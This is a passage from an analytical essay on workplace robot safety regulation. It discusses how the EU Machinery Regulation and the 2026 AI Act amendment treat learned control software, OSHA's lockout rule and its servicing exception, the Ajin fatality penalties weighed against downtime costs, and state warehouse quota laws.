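The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that the term also covers models that stop learning before sale, because their unpredictability comes from training. This describes the risk reasonably well, since a frozen network can fail to detect a hand just as easily as one that is still learning. But it fits the regulation's wording less well. For instance, the risk assessment must cover hazards from a machine's "intended evolution" during its life, which suggests that the machine continues to change. Cautious manufacturers will get an outside assessment for frozen safety networks too, at least until courts or official guidance settle the point.

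These requirements apply to the design and sale of machines. Manufacturers may continue to supply machines that they placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027, and robots already in use do not have to meet the new rules. Most robots in European workplaces in 2027 will therefore predate those rules. A plant manager who tapes over a gate switch breaches national workplace-safety law rather than these requirements, and the consequences depend on who inspects the plant.

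### The AI Act after July 2026

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, originally required high-risk AI systems in machinery to meet both the Act's own requirements and those for machines. On 27 July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved machinery to another section of the Act's first annex, so only a few of the Act's articles still apply directly, including the one that defines which systems are high-risk.

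The requirements have been postponed and moved to the Machinery Regulation, where the European Commission must add equivalent ones that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy, as well as its articles on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Incident reports could be especially valuable for learned control, because existing injury records rarely show what kind of software was moving the robot.

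Manufacturers will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general requirements from January 2027, but the additional requirements for AI will apply later, which could take more than 18 months. EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that no harmonised AI standards exist yet under the regulation. Manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. EUROGIP considers that the reform's effect depends on what the Commission puts into the new requirements.

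The amendment also narrowed what counts as a safety component under the AI Act. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under the recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or automation does not fulfil a safety function.

A policy trained to shorten the cycle time should fall under the second half of the definition if nothing else would stop the arm, because the policy's failure could then kill somebody. This should hold even though its purpose sounds like performance optimisation. With a safety-rated controller in place, a manufacturer could argue that the policy's failure endangers nobody. The legal status of the same neural network may therefore depend on the equipment around it. That seems right, but the manufacturer's argument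 fails if somebody disables that equipment.

### Whether strict rules delay safer machines

Industry complains that slow or duplicated approval keeps better machines out of factories. The EU accepted part of this complaint in the 2026 amendment, which attributes a heavier burden than expected to late standards and late preparation by national authorities.

Slow approval can also make a plant less safe. Suppose an ordinary scanner stops the robot whenever a carton enters its zone, while a learned camera system can tell cartons from people. The camera would prevent needless stops, so operators would have less reason to disable it than the scanner. If approval takes two years, the plant spends that time relying on a scanner that people are tempted to bypass.

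If the camera misses one person in 10,000 and people approach the robot 100 times a shift, it will miss someone about once every 100 shifts. The robot may not be close enough to hit them each time, but this is still far too often for the only safeguard. The plant could keep the scanner for the protective stop and use the camera to slow the robot or change its task before anyone reaches the scanner's zone. That would recover some output without waiting for the camera to be approved as a safety component. The robot would still have to stop for a carton in the scanner's zone, so industry is right that part of the benefit has to wait.

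The argument is therefore strongest for updates to a policy that works inside limits enforced by other equipment. Requiring the full set of tests for every such update would keep plants on old versions that may jam more often. The argument is much weaker for the equipment that enforces the limits, because a mistake there affects every movement the robot makes.

### The American lockout rule and its exception

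The United States has no federal standard specific to robots. OSHA relies on its general rules for guarding machines and controlling hazardous energy, and on the general duty clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. Inspectors can use a voluntary standard such as R15.06 as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard, but breaching the standard does not automatically break the law.

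OSHA's lockout rule, issued in 1989, applies when someone services a machine that could start unexpectedly or release stored energy. It covers unjamming and cleaning as well as repairs. Workers must shut the machine down, isolate it from its energy sources, attach their locks, release any stored energy and check that it is de-energized. When several people work on a machine, each needs a personal lock. Employers must have written procedures, train their staff and inspect the use of each procedure at least once a year.

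Push buttons, selector switches and other control devices do not count as isolation, so an interlocked gate that stops the robot is not lockout, however reliable its circuit. In 2019, OSHA asked for evidence on whether it should accept modern control circuits for some of these tasks and how robots affect that decision. Such a circuit could make a cell safe in seconds, and people would be more likely to use it than a procedure that takes two minutes. But a worker can see a physical lock, keep its only key and be fairly sure that a software update will not undo its protection.

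The rule already has an exception for minor tool changes, adjustments and other small servicing jobs during normal production. The work must be routine, repetitive and integral to production, and the employer must provide other effective protection, which may include an interlock with a safety-rated stop. Changing a welding tip several times a shift could plausibly count as such work, but at Ajin none of the protections people relied on kept the robot from moving.

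If a new learned policy jams three times an hour, the employer could more easily call clearing jams "routine" and "repetitive" and claim the exception. People would then enter more often with less protection than a lock gives. Before relying on the exception, a plant should at least have to show that its alternative protection also works when the policy tries to recover by itself.

A lockout certainly works when it is applied, and one lock on the gate would have saved Elsea. But the rule depends on people using the lock every time, and it cannot ensure that a supervisor will enforce it at three in the morning when the line is stopped.

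### Whether penalties outweigh lost output

OSHA's *Auto Parts Manufacturer Agrees to Implement Aggressive Safety and Health Policies* (2020) reports that the agency cited Ajin for 23 violations, 19 of them classed as egregious and wilful. The maximum criminal fine of $500,000, the restitution and the later civil penalties total about $2.83 million.

Honda could have charged Matsu $20,000 for each minute a line was stopped. At that rate, Ajin's criminal fine equals 25 minutes of downtime, and everything it had to pay equals less than two and a half hours. The comparison mixes two suppliers and two customers, but it shows how small the largest available fine can look to a manager watching a stopped line.

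The result is less extreme over a longer period. Under the generous estimate above, following the lockout procedure would have reduced output on Elsea's line by about 20 frames a shift. Suppose the company earns $10 on each frame and the line runs two shifts a day for 300 days a year. Lockout then costs $120,000 a year, and it would take almost 24 years to add up to $2.83 million. On fines and restitution alone, skipping lockout would pay if the company expected a case like Elsea's less than once in 24 years on that line. The $10 and the shift pattern are invented, but federal criminal cases over workplace deaths are rare enough that the conclusion would hold with quite different figures.

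This leaves out lawsuits, higher insurance costs, lost customers and the stopped line after an accident, and most managers' wish that nobody dies. Still, it suggests that raising the fine is an inefficient way to change behaviour. Because the fine is imposed only once in decades, doubling it affects behaviour on any given shift less than providing a lock that takes ten seconds to apply.

The other part of Ajin's sentence was meant to change what happened on each shift. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company had to spend three years on probation under a safety plan overseen by an outside auditor. The plan required a full review of the lockout procedures, weekly inspections and a way for employees to report concerns anonymously. Ajin also had to appoint a safety compliance officer, and it stayed in OSHA's programme for severe violators.

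Weekly inspections raise the chance of getting caught much more than a larger fine would. But if people behave well only while the inspector is watching, as they apparently did during OSHA's visit before the death, 52 visits a year may find no more than one visit would. Anonymous reports are more promising because workers know what happens on the night shift. The published terms don't mention production targets, so the plan seems not to have addressed production pressure. Both press releases date from the sentencing, so they cannot show whether injuries or unlocked entries became less common.

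### Limits on the pace of work

Unions and many warehouse workers object that all of these measures control the machine but leave the pace of work to the employer, so they want limits on the pace itself.

The EU Machinery Regulation lists "avoiding a machine-determined work rate" among the ergonomic principles that designers must take into account. It requires manufacturers to reduce strain as far as possible but sets no maximum number of parts per hour.

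Several American states regulate quotas in large warehouses. California's law, in force since 2022, requires employers to tell workers in writing what quota applies to them and what may happen if they miss it. Employers may not enforce a quota that prevents people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety laws. New York and Minnesota passed similar laws. In Minnesota, an injury rate at least 30% above the industry average triggers an investigation. New York has since required large warehouse employers to run programmes to reduce ergonomic injuries.

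These laws regulate how employers use quotas but don't set a safe level. They also apply only to warehouses, so they don't cover a car-parts factory with a target of 420 frames a shift. Disclosure still helps, because injury records seldom show the target that was in force when somebody got hurt.

In 2024, California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million under the law for more than 59,000 violations at two warehouses, finding that it had not given workers written notice of their quotas. Amazon denied having fixed quotas and appealed. The fines came to $100 per violation and, in total, about five minutes of Amazon's revenue that year.

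Regulators have found it harder to act against the pace of work itself. Congress repealed OSHA's ergonomics standard in 2001, so the agency had to use the general duty clause against Amazon. In a December 2024 settlement, Amazon agreed to pay $145,000 and take measures against ergonomic risks at its warehouses nationwide, but the settlement sets no maximum pick rate. Washington State's regulator had cited Amazon warehouses for a hazardous pace of work, but a judge ruled in Amazon's favour after a hearing, and the state's appeals board vacated the citations.

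The Washington case shows that where there is no legal limit on work pace, a regulator must prove that a particular pace is hazardous for a particular job, against an employer with far better data. A fixed limit, such as the 1,940 picks a shift in Amazon's own Elderwand study, would be much easier to enforce. It would also be crude, because a pick can mean lifting a paperback or a bag of dog food, and people differ in what they can do safely. Labour's case for limits is strong where injury records show a pattern, but a single limit for every job would probably be too strict for some and too lax for others.

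Designers can make the operator's pace less dependent on the robot's. If the operator of the milling cell loads castings by hand, a rack that holds 20 of them lets the robot continue for ten minutes while the operator rests or does something else. But at 30 seconds per casting, someone still has to lift 960 of them in an eight-hour shift.
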